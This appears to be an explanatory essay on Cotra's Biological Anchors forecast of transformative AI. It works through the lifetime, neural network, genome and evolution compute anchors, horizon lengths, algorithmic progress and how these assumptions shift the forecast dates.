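Cotra expected developers to need less computation than this figure, because animal populations are probably much larger than a search for intelligence requires, and survival is a noisy test of an animal's abilities. She allowed for this by giving the distribution a tail towards lower values. But she kept the figure as the median, partly because she might have missed other computation, such as the chemistry inside the cells of early animals.

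The anchor seems high compared with actual AI systems. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft using about as much compute as a hundredth of a second of evolution at this rate. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish.

### The missing environment

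The evolution anchor includes the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Animals evolved by finding food, escaping predators and competing with one another, so a program that repeated the process would need some version of that environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews estimates of how much computation this would take, which range from almost nothing to far more than the anchor itself.

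Nuño Sempere, who raised the objection, suggested the game Minecraft and simulations of the atmosphere as possible reference points. Running a computer powerful enough for Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running the hardware for one atmospheric simulation for that long would take 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both are negligible next to a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. At the other extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose considered simulating life atom by atom. This would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP at one FLOP per atom per second, a rate that Ahuja and Schmidt think is probably much too low.

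The low estimates are hard to accept because they count only the compute for a single simulated world on one machine, while the anchor assumes 10²¹ animals alive at once. If developers used as much compute for the environment as for the nervous systems, each animal's surroundings would get 10⁴ FLOP/s, which is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per square meter of the Earth's surface. That might be enough for a crude world. If each animal needed a million times as much, the total would rise to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

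Cotra expected the environment to need much less computation than the model. This is reasonable for a model that learns from text, since the text already exists. It is harder to defend for a rerun of evolution, because nobody knows how simple a simulated world can be and still produce intelligence.

Another approach is to estimate how much computation the Earth's energy supply could support. Ege Erdil started with the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and used Landauer's principle to convert it into a maximum number of bit erasures. He reduced this by about 11 OOM, mainly because real systems are much less efficient than the theoretical limit and most of the energy doesn't contribute to evolution. This left 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human brain and body instead of the theoretical limit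 and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. But simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself, so an energy budget doesn't determine how much computation a simulated environment would need.

A separate problem is that people can only ask this question on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so evolution on Earth may have been unusually fast or lucky. Erdil thinks correcting for this would add at most six orders of magnitude, and possibly nothing if the important abilities evolved recently.

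These corrections have a limited effect on Cotra's forecast, because she gives the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight and it already requires the most compute of the six. Raising its compute estimate mostly lowers the chance that developers can afford enough compute this century and hardly moves the median date. The corrections matter more to people who use the anchor as an upper bound.

### Training a brain-sized network

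The neural network anchors have most of the weight in the forecast. Cotra assumes that a transformative model would run on about as much compute as a brain, and that it would otherwise resemble the largest neural networks of 2020. She estimates its training cost with this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, in FLOP.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. It is the amount of experience that counts as one data point.
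- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants that describe how the number of data points needed grows with the size of the model. The model needs K × P^α of them.

The last three terms, H × K × P^α, give the subjective seconds of training.

For F, Cotra uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central figure for the brain. In the 2021 interview, she explained that she raised the brain figure by a couple of orders of magnitude because human designs tend to be that much worse than natural ones. A camera, for example, captures less detail than an eye and takes more energy to manufacture. But she also lowered the figure by about one order of magnitude because a transformative model doesn't need to do everything a brain does.

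To estimate P, Cotra needs to know how much computation each parameter uses per second. A typical network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. She guesses that a transformative model would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people speak and read, and how quickly they react. Each parameter would then use between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per second, so a model running on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra settles on about 30 FLOP per second per parameter, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain. GPT-3 had less than a thousandth as many.

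In a worked example elsewhere in the report, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. Because α is less than 1, the amount of data needed grows more slowly than the number of parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters needs 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as many data points.

This formula makes the neural network anchors especially sensitive to the brain estimate. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as Cotra assumed, F rises tenfold. P also rises tenfold, because Cotra derives it from F, and the larger model needs 6.3 times as much data. Training compute therefore rises 63-fold, or 1.8 OOM, which Cotra rounds to about 2. Carlsmith's range for the brain, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, spans 4 OOM, which becomes about 7 OOM in training compute. In the lifetime and genome anchors, an extra OOM of brain compute adds only 1 OOM to training compute, because the length of a childhood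 and the size of the genome stay the same.

### Effective horizon length

Cotra called the effective horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. It measures how much experience is needed, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model's parameters made it better or worse. A language model's next-word prediction can be checked immediately, so the model's horizon is about one word, or less than a second. In an example from Epoch AI, a model that reads a sentence and then answers a true-or-false question has a horizon about as long as the sentence.

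The horizon can be much shorter than the whole task. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that its weaker long-term strategy mattered less.

Cotra thought many useful jobs had short horizons, including customer service, routine programming and some factory work. But she doubted that a model with only these skills would be transformative. A transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar jobs or new areas of science about as efficiently as a person does, and standard training methods are much less efficient. She didn't expect researchers to design a good enough learning method by hand, but they might train a model to become a good learner, an approach called meta-learning.

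In meta-learning, a data point might be an entire attempt to learn something new. Evolution probably improved animals' ability to learn over many generations, each lasting months or years, so Cotra started by assuming a horizon of that length.

Cotra illustrated the cost of training with a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, which puts the model between a bee and a mouse in scale. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million at 2020 prices. Nobody had built such a model by 2020, and Cotra thought the price was enough to explain why, since the model wouldn't have been very valuable.

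Researchers may also find ways to shorten the horizon. They can reward a model for steps that are likely to help later, much as adults praise children for doing homework. They can also break a long chain of reasoning into short steps that a model can learn separately. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones, and the remaining long-term skills may be simple enough to learn from a few examples.

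Most training would probably involve a mixture of horizons, and a small share of long ones can account for most of the average. If 1% of the data points last a year and the rest last a second, the average is more than three days. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take about 32 years. With a fraction of 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. Lowering the fraction to 20% raises the effective horizon to 4.4 years and multiplies the training compute by about 150,000.

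Since Cotra couldn't narrow this down, she divided the possibilities into three groups and treated each as a separate anchor. Within each group she spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Anchor | Range of horizons | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours |
| Long horizon | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year |

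(For the long horizon, Cotra's text gives a lower limit of 8.8 hours. The table uses the limit in Epoch AI's guide, which is the one that fits her median of a year.)

A later paper, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, tentatively concludes that horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. Horizon length is difficult to measure accurately, and the formula doesn't account for techniques that can save compute, such as curriculum learning, in which a model starts with easier tasks.

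### The medium-horizon case, step by step

The medium-horizon anchor is the one that Cotra considered most likely. With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the number of data points is:

1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴

This is about two data points per parameter. Each one lasts 8.8 hours, or about 3.2 × 10⁴ subjective seconds:

6.5 × 10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁴ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ subjective seconds

The model therefore needs about 650 billion years of experience. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the total is:

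10¹⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁹ = 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra's own median is lower, about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. She used a probability distribution for every input, including K and α, so multiplying one typical value of each doesn't reproduce her result exactly. The same multiplication gives 2 × 10³² FLOP for the short horizon and 2 × 10³⁸ for the long one, while her medians are 10³¹ and 10³⁸. The differences are up to about 1.3 OOM, small next to the 9 OOM between the shortest and longest horizons.

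At the 2020 price of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $300,000 trillion, thousands of times the world's annual economic output. Under this anchor, transformative AI was unaffordable in 2020 and would remain so until hardware and algorithms improved enormously.

### A network with as many parameters as the genome

The human genome contains about 750 million bytes of information, far too little to specify each connection in the brain. Evolution selected among compact sets of instructions for building brains rather than among all possible brains. For the genome anchor, Cotra assumes researchers could do something similar, and sets P to 7.5 × 10⁸.

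The model still runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. Cotra uses only long horizons here, from 1 to 32 years with an average of about five, because the anchor follows the way evolution worked, with feedback roughly once a generation. Her median is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below the long-horizon neural network. Nearly all of the saving comes from having 400,000 times fewer parameters, which means far fewer data points. (The shortcut from the previous example gives about 4 × 10³⁴, again somewhat above Cotra's median.)

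Taken literally, the anchor requires a very unusual network. It would use each parameter in millions of operations per second, while ordinary networks use each one in perhaps 1 to 100 operations each time they run. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a network soon, because if it were easy, they would already have done it to save compute. Existing training methods might also not work on it.

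She found it more plausible that an ordinary large network might learn most of what it needs from short-horizon data and require long-horizon experience for only a small core of abilities. The size of the genome would then be a guess at the size of that core.

The video game example counts against both readings. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If 7.5 × 10⁸ data points of one hour each were enough to train a mouse-like learner, doing so in 2020 would have cost under $3 million rather than $200 million. Researchers had tried to build models that learn complex new skills in minutes or hours, and Cotra would have expected them to succeed at that price.

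### Ruling out compute that was already affordable

The distributions described so far give some probability to amounts of compute that companies could already buy in 2020. If one of those amounts had been enough, Cotra reasoned, some company would probably have trained a transformative model, or at least have made a great deal of money from something close to it. She therefore adjusted every distribution in the same way:

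- Below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used for AlphaStar, she set the probability to zero.
- Above 10²⁷ FLOP, she made no reduction.
- Between the two, she reduced the probability by less and less as the amount of compute rose.

She then rescaled what was left so that each distribution again added up to 100%.

The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, and its median rose from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others less than 5%. Cotra also treated these losses as evidence against the anchors themselves when she chose their weights.

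The argument is convincing at the bottom of the range but much less so at the top. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and companies could easily have spent several times that on something more promising. But 10²⁷ FLOP would have cost about $10 billion in 2020, and no company had spent anywhere near that much on a training run, so the absence of transformative AI is little evidence of what such a run would have produced. Companies might also have held back because they didn't know that more compute would work, or how to use it. Cotra's gradual reduction allows for some of this.

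### Medians and weights

Cotra chose the weights partly by starting with the anchor that requires the most compute and working down. She thought there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough with 2020 algorithms. She could imagine someone defending 75%, but not 50% or less. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute, or less, would be enough. She assigned 35 of those 80 percentage points to the three anchors that require the least compute, and the other 45 to the medium- and long-horizon anchors.

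| Anchor | Main assumption | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning about as efficient as a child's, with a 3 OOM penalty | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
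| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

The neural network anchors together have 65% of the weight. Epoch AI's guide gives the same total but lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, and some of its medians differ from Cotra's by up to a factor of ten. The table uses the figures from Cotra's report.

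Cotra regarded the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default because it assumes that researchers find no shortcuts. She put more weight on the medium horizon because she expected ways of shortening feedback to save 2 or 3 OOM and thought 5 or 6 less likely. She still gave the short horizon 20%, partly because several researchers told her that most of the training compute might go to learning to predict what happens next. In the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

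As a rough check, Cotra compared her framework with the AI systems of 2020. The framework implied that those systems should be only somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which she thought was not obviously wrong. The comparison can't distinguish well between nearby anchors, because there is no common scale for the abilities of a bee and a language model. Cotra said in the interview that her combined estimate of the compute needed spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

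### Dewey's shorter estimate

Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) starts from budgets instead of biology. It followed Cotra's report and relied heavily on her data, but took about 10 pages where hers took about 160. (A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation that aims only for the right order of magnitude.)

Dewey considered projects that spend between $1 billion and $100 billion on a training run. Large physics and space projects typically cost about $1 billion, and $100 billion is closer to a year's spending on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, scaled to the size of the 2020 economy. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Dewey expected it to buy between 10¹⁹ and 10²³ within 20 to 50 years. The largest training runs would then use between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ FLOP.

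*Fermi estimate of future training runs* also estimates that a model would need at most 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters to match a brain at anything the brain can do in one second. Dewey thought a model could probably handle longer tasks by repeating such one-second steps, as a person does when reasoning through a problem. If so, longer tasks would not require a larger model, although slow feedback could still make training expensive.

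Dewey's range of training runs covers Cotra's medians for the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, and stops just below the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Dewey assumes that algorithms don't improve significantly for the whole 20 to 50 years. A gain of only half an order of magnitude in algorithmic efficiency would bring the medium-horizon median within reach of the largest budget.

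## How the 2020 report handled algorithmic progress, and what leaving it out does

Dewey's estimate keeps algorithms fixed, but Cotra let them improve. Once she had a compute requirement for each anchor, she forecast how many FLOP a dollar would buy, how much a developer would spend on one training run, and how far better algorithms would lower the requirement. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, all three forecasts are logistic curves, which grow by a steady percentage at first, then flatten as they approach a ceiling. The forecasts run from 2025 to 2100. According to Epoch AI's guide, Cotra started in 2025 because she expected training runs to grow unusually fast before then and more slowly afterwards.

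### The price of compute

Cotra expected the price of compute to halve about every 2.5 years, so FLOP per dollar would grow by 0.12 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. She expected this growth to level off after 6 OOM, which would take 50 years at the full rate. Computing had gained about twice as many OOM in the 60 years before 2020.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the report to show that the rate is a compromise between two trends. From 2008 to 2018, prices fell more slowly than before, and Cotra thought this recent trend was probably the better guide. But the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of hardware, so she didn't want to project the slower trend over most of a century. Nvidia's A100 chip, which replaced the V100 in 2020, also suggested that progress was speeding up again.

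For the next 20 years or so, Cotra could list specific improvements:

- More efficient transistors would give a factor of about 3.
- Chips designed for deep learning would give a factor of about 6. Less precise arithmetic would contribute a factor of about 2, and spending less on moving data around a factor of about 3.
- If chip designs changed more slowly, manufacturers could spread their research costs over more years, for a factor of about 2.
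- Buyers could also use each chip for longer before it became obsolete, for another factor of 2.
- Larger production runs and further optimization would give a last factor of 2.

Multiplied together, these improvements make compute 144 times cheaper, or 2.2 OOM. Halving the price every 2.5 years for 20 years gives 2.4 OOM, so they account for most of the projected decline up to about 2040. Beyond that, Cotra relied on improvements that nobody had identified, or on new kinds of hardware such as optical computing.

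She thought these price forecasts were the estimates in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's own forecasts. Two years later she raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, because the A100 did two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100 she had used, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and developers were getting more computation out of each chip.

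### Spending

The most expensive published training run in 2020, AlphaStar's, had cost about $1 million. Cotra assumed that someone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025, which would require spending to double every six months.

Cotra then asked what a company might pay in 2040 for a model it expected to be transformative. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash. They were worth close to $1 trillion each and could perhaps borrow 10 to 50% of their value, so a company might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project. Some of the money would go to salaries, data and smaller experiments. Cotra guessed that a whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run, and settled on $100 billion for the run.

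Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling about every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, or 0.15 OOM a year, though Hadshar lists her figure as 2.5 years. Either rate is much slower than the 0.49 OOM a year that Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates for growth in training costs between 2009 and July 2022.

To set a limit on spending for a single training run, Cotra looked at the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP spread over five years, and the Apollo program, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. She set the limit at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. In 2021, 1% of US GDP was $233 billion. If spending doubled every two years from $1 billion in 2025, it would reach the limit in about 2042.

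### Algorithms, anchor by anchor

Cotra gave each anchor its own rate and ceiling for algorithmic progress. The last column below shows how long algorithms would take to reach the ceiling if they kept improving at the full rate.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Ceiling (OOM) | Median by 2100 (FLOP) | Years to ceiling at full rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
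| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 | 2 | 10²⁶ | 23 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 | 2 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 20 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 | 3 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 30 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 | 3 | 3 × 10³¹ | 20 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 | 4 | 10³⁴ | 27 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 | 5 | 10³⁶ | 33 |

(The short-horizon figures don't quite match, because Cotra rounded them.)

A halving time of 2 years equals 0.15 OOM of progress a year, and a halving time of 3.5 years equals 0.09 OOM. Cotra assumed slower progress and a lower ceiling for the anchors that require less compute. She reasoned that if a transformative model needs little compute even with 2020 algorithms, those algorithms must already be fairly good for the purpose, which leaves less room to improve them.

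This brings the anchors closer together. The lifetime and evolution medians are 13 OOM apart in 2020 and 10 OOM apart by 2100. Even in 2100, the lifetime median is 100 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra attributes to an actual human lifetime, so on her central assumptions machines would still learn much less efficiently than people.

She also considered the chance that a breakthrough would make a transformative model feasible when the required compute had been out of reach. Her spreadsheet has a separate input for the probability that the requirement exceeds every anchor, and that probability can decrease from 2025 to 2100.

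### Why Cotra slowed the published rates

Most of Cotra's evidence pointed to faster progress than she assumed. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, implied that the compute needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months. The same study reported that commercial software for a standard kind of optimization problem had halved its solving time every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, on unchanged hardware. Paul Christiano told her that an older survey of six fields by Grace was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

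Cotra thought that these figures would probably overstate progress towards a transformative model, for three reasons:

- The studies covered narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could try to improve directly.
- Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could measure progress on one. Any gains would have to come indirectly, for example from a better design for language models that also happened to help.
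- A transformative model might need several abilities, such as vision, language and control of movement. Halving its training compute might then require separate advances in each.

Cotra lengthened the halving times accordingly but gave no formula. Hadshar works backwards from the results and estimates that Cotra multiplied the halving times by about 1.7, which turns 14 months into two years and 21 months into three. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers might prefer to adjust in the other direction. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later concluded that those readers would have been right.

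The reasons are plausible, but none is quantified. The second is also weaker than it looks, because a general-purpose language model is a product that large groups of researchers try to improve, and much of what reduces the compute needed to train it could also apply to a more capable successor.

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on the compute requirement, prices or spending.

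A test of Cotra's model seems at first to show that this hardly mattered. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of the questions resembled the model's inputs, so Hadshar could put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
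|---|---|---|
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the required compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |

The slower growth in spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, though their question covered only image classification up to 2030. To copy Cotra's adjustment, Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, but the results barely changed.

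The ceilings probably explain why. If algorithms can lower the medium-horizon requirement by only 3 OOM, they reach that limit in 16 years at the faster rate and 27 at the slower one. With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI is around 2090, by which time algorithms would have reached the ceiling at either rate. The test therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if algorithms improved both faster and further than Cotra allowed.

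### A worked illustration

A simple calculation illustrates how much algorithmic progress can matter. It assumes constant growth and is not a reconstruction of Cotra's forecast. It starts in 2020 from 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about what it took to train GPT-3. Cotra's medium-horizon requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 11 orders of magnitude more.

Suppose that physical training compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year (0.556 orders of magnitude), the rate that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes from Epoch AI's later figures. Coincidentally, Cotra and Davidson expected the same growth rate for effective compute, which also includes algorithmic progress. According to the retrospective, they assumed that algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI estimated a factor of 3.

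| Algorithmic progress | Growth in effective compute (OOM per year) | Years to close the gap | Date | OOM supplied by algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 20 | 2040 | 0 |
| 1.3× a year | 0.67 | 16 | 2036 | 1.9 |
| 3× a year | 1.03 | 11 | 2031 | 5.1 |

Leaving out algorithmic progress makes the forecast date about 4 years later if algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, and about 9 years later if they improve by a factor of 3. At the faster rate, algorithms close nearly half of the gap.

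The last row also exceeds Cotra's ceiling, since she allowed only 3 OOM of algorithmic progress for this anchor. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would reach that ceiling after about 6 years. Compute would have to supply the other 8 OOM, and the gap would close after 14 years instead of 11. Correcting Cotra's rate from 1.3x to 3x a year but keeping her ceiling would therefore miss more than a third of the correction's effect.

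With Cotra's own assumptions about prices and spending, leaving out algorithms makes a much larger difference. In her original spreadsheet, a training run in 2025 costs $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The medium-horizon requirement is 7.9 OOM higher. Suppose that each input grows at her full rate until it reaches its ceiling:

- Spending adds 0.15 OOM a year, prices 0.12 and algorithms 0.15, for a total of 0.42. Spending reaches its cap in about 2042, and effective compute meets the requirement in about 2044.
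- Without algorithms, growth is only 0.27 OOM a year, and physical compute is still about 3 OOM short when spending reaches its cap. After that, it grows by just 0.13 OOM a year, so it doesn't meet the requirement until about 2066.

The omission now delays the forecast date by 22 years rather than 4, because most of the missing progress has to be made up after spending growth slows. (Cotra's curves start to flatten before they reach their ceilings, so they would give later dates in both cases.) Her tenfold correction to the price of compute in 2022 moves the first of these dates by only about three years.

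### Too late or too early

In these examples, leaving out algorithmic progress always makes the forecast too late. The compute requirement is estimated for 2020 algorithms, so it falls as methods improve. A forecaster who keeps it fixed predicts when developers will reach the 2020 requirement, though by then they will need less compute.

Epoch AI's *projecting compute trends* compares its projection for the largest training run of 2025 with the six anchors. The run would use about 10²⁵·⁹ FLOP, less than the median requirement of any anchor. But if algorithms had become 3 times as efficient every year since 2020, it would be equivalent to a run of about 10²⁸·³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, just above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸.

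A forecaster who starts from the raw lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP makes the opposite error and predicts transformative AI too early. That much compute is enough only for a machine that learns as efficiently as a brain, so anyone who expects transformative AI as soon as a training run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP is assuming that algorithms that efficient will exist by then.

Developers had passed that mark by 2022. Google trained its PaLM language model with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as Epoch AI notes, and PaLM was not transformative.

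Both errors fit into one formula. Call the raw lifetime figure L. Suppose that 2020 algorithms need G times as much compute as a brain to learn the same things, and that algorithms have become A times as efficient since 2020. Then:

physical compute required = L × G / A

In 2020, A is 1 and the requirement is L × G. As algorithms improve, A rises and the requirement falls. The requirement equals L, the raw lifetime figure, only when A reaches G, at which point machines learn as efficiently as people.

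If the medium-horizon anchor is right, G is 3 × 10¹⁰, because 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is that many times larger than 10²⁴. With the growth rates from the illustration, and algorithms improving 3 times a year, the possible treatments give very different answers:

| What the forecaster includes | Time from 2020 until crossing |
|---|---|
| Both the efficiency gap (G) and algorithmic progress (A) | 11 years |
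| The gap, but no progress | 20 years |
| Neither (the raw lifetime figure) | 11 months |
| Progress, but no gap | 6 months |

The error in the raw figure depends on G, which nobody has measured. Cotra's first guess for G with the lifetime anchor was 1,000. With that value, the full calculation gives 3.4 years, and the raw figure is too early by about two and a half years instead of ten.

Some other biological figures also depend on algorithms that may not exist. Moravec and Kurzweil assumed finished software, and the genome anchor, taken literally, assumes a network with unusually few parameters. Ignoring the missing algorithms makes these forecasts too early. The evolution anchor assumes only that developers can match natural selection. Cotra expected them to beat it, so leaving out algorithmic progress makes that forecast too late.

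### Counting the same progress twice

The last row of the table double-counts algorithmic progress. The forecaster starts from a figure that assumes brain-like learning, then lowers it because algorithms are improving. But machines need much of that improvement just to learn like brains, and only progress beyond that point can lower the requirement below L.

L may not be a minimum, because a machine might eventually learn more efficiently than a person, which would make A larger than G. But the forecaster would have to argue for that separately, since a trend in the efficiency of image classifiers or language models doesn't show how their efficiency compares with the brain's.

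Cotra avoided most of this problem. She multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000 before applying any algorithmic progress, so that, like the other requirements, it assumed 2020 algorithms. She also gave the lifetime anchor the slowest algorithmic progress and one of the two lowest ceilings on that progress. A smaller overlap may remain, because her requirements already allow researchers a few years to learn how to use 2020 methods at a much larger scale. If measured algorithmic progress in the early 2020s includes some of that work, a forecaster who subtracts all the measured progress from her requirements counts the overlap twice.

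Even when the requirement is for the right year, a forecaster can double count algorithmic progress by both lowering the requirement as algorithms improve and counting each physical FLOP as worth more. In the illustration where algorithms improve threefold each year, this mistake would close the gap in about 7 years instead of 11. Epoch AI's direct approach model makes the mistake easier to avoid by keeping the compute requirement and algorithmic progress as separate inputs.

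The boundary between hardware and algorithms causes a similar problem. Cotra's price forecast includes a factor of 2 from switching to less precise arithmetic. Lower precision lets a chip perform more operations per second, but it also requires training methods that tolerate it. If a forecaster measures algorithmic progress by the fall in the dollar cost of training, the saving appears in both that measure and the price of compute. Measuring algorithmic progress in FLOP avoids this, because a less precise operation still counts as one operation.

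## How many years the choice of anchor is worth

Cotra's model combined the requirements, prices, spending and algorithms, and gave about an 8% chance that the compute for a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI lists 2031 as the year the chance reaches 10%, and 2052 as the median.

These dates estimate when the compute becomes affordable, and transformative AI could arrive later or earlier. In a summary posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah lists Cotra's reasons why it might come later: developers might lack suitable data or training environments, or regulation might stall the field. It might come earlier if researchers find a cheaper way to build it, or if a model with uneven abilities is enough. Cotra guessed that these possibilities roughly cancel out and rounded the median to 2050. Karnofsky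 notes that she thought her forecasting model was probably too aggressive about the next few years, when researchers have little time to find cheaper methods, and too conservative about dates more than 50 years away. Her most aggressive plausible median was 2040, and her most conservative was 2080.

### Each anchor on its own

The calculation that put the medium-horizon date at about 2044 also works for the other anchors. It assumes constant growth, with every input improving at Cotra's full rate until it reaches its ceiling.

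Turning these dates into probabilities requires a spread around each median. In a reply under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra said she had aimed for roughly 5 orders of magnitude of uncertainty in either direction. The table's figures assume that this is a 90% range and that the distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so they approximate her model rather than reproduce her own curves.

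| Anchor | Weight | Median date | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2029 | 55% | 98% | over 99% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 2037 | 20% | 87% | 99% |
| Genome | 10% | 2044 | 5% | 68% | 98% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 2044 | 3% | 61% | 95% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 2062 | under 1% | 26% | 79% |
| Evolution | 10% | 2077 | under 1% | 5% | 55% |
| None of these | 10% | never | 0% | 0% | 0% |
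| All combined | 100% | 2049 | 8% | 52% | 80% |
| Cotra's published result | 100% | 2052 | 8% | 47% | 78% |

The approximation is close to the published result, but its mid-century dates are a few years earlier because it leaves out the gradual flattening of Cotra's curves.

The choice of anchor moves the median date by 48 years, from 2029 to 2077. Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress for the genome anchor, so it gives the same date as the medium-horizon anchor even though it requires only a tenth as much compute.

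### Converting orders of magnitude into years

A gap in OOM divided by the yearly growth of effective compute, also in OOM, gives the gap in years, as long as no input reaches its ceiling. The table below uses Cotra's full rate for the medium horizon (0.42 OOM, or 2.6-fold, a year) and the two rates from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year).

| Change in the requirement | OOM | Years at 2.6× | Years at 3.6× | Years at 10.7× |
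|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime to evolution | 13 | 31 | 23 | 13 |
| Short to long horizon, Cotra's medians | 7 | 17 | 13 | 7 |
| Short to long horizon, medians in Epoch AI's guide | 5 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Lifetime to medium horizon | 6.5 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Raw lifetime figure (10²⁴) to the lifetime median (10²⁸) | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Brain estimate ten times higher, neural network anchors | 1.8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

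Carlsmith's full range of estimates for the brain's compute translates to about 7 orders of magnitude of training compute. Moving from one end of that range to the other shifts the forecast by about as many years as switching between a short and a long horizon.

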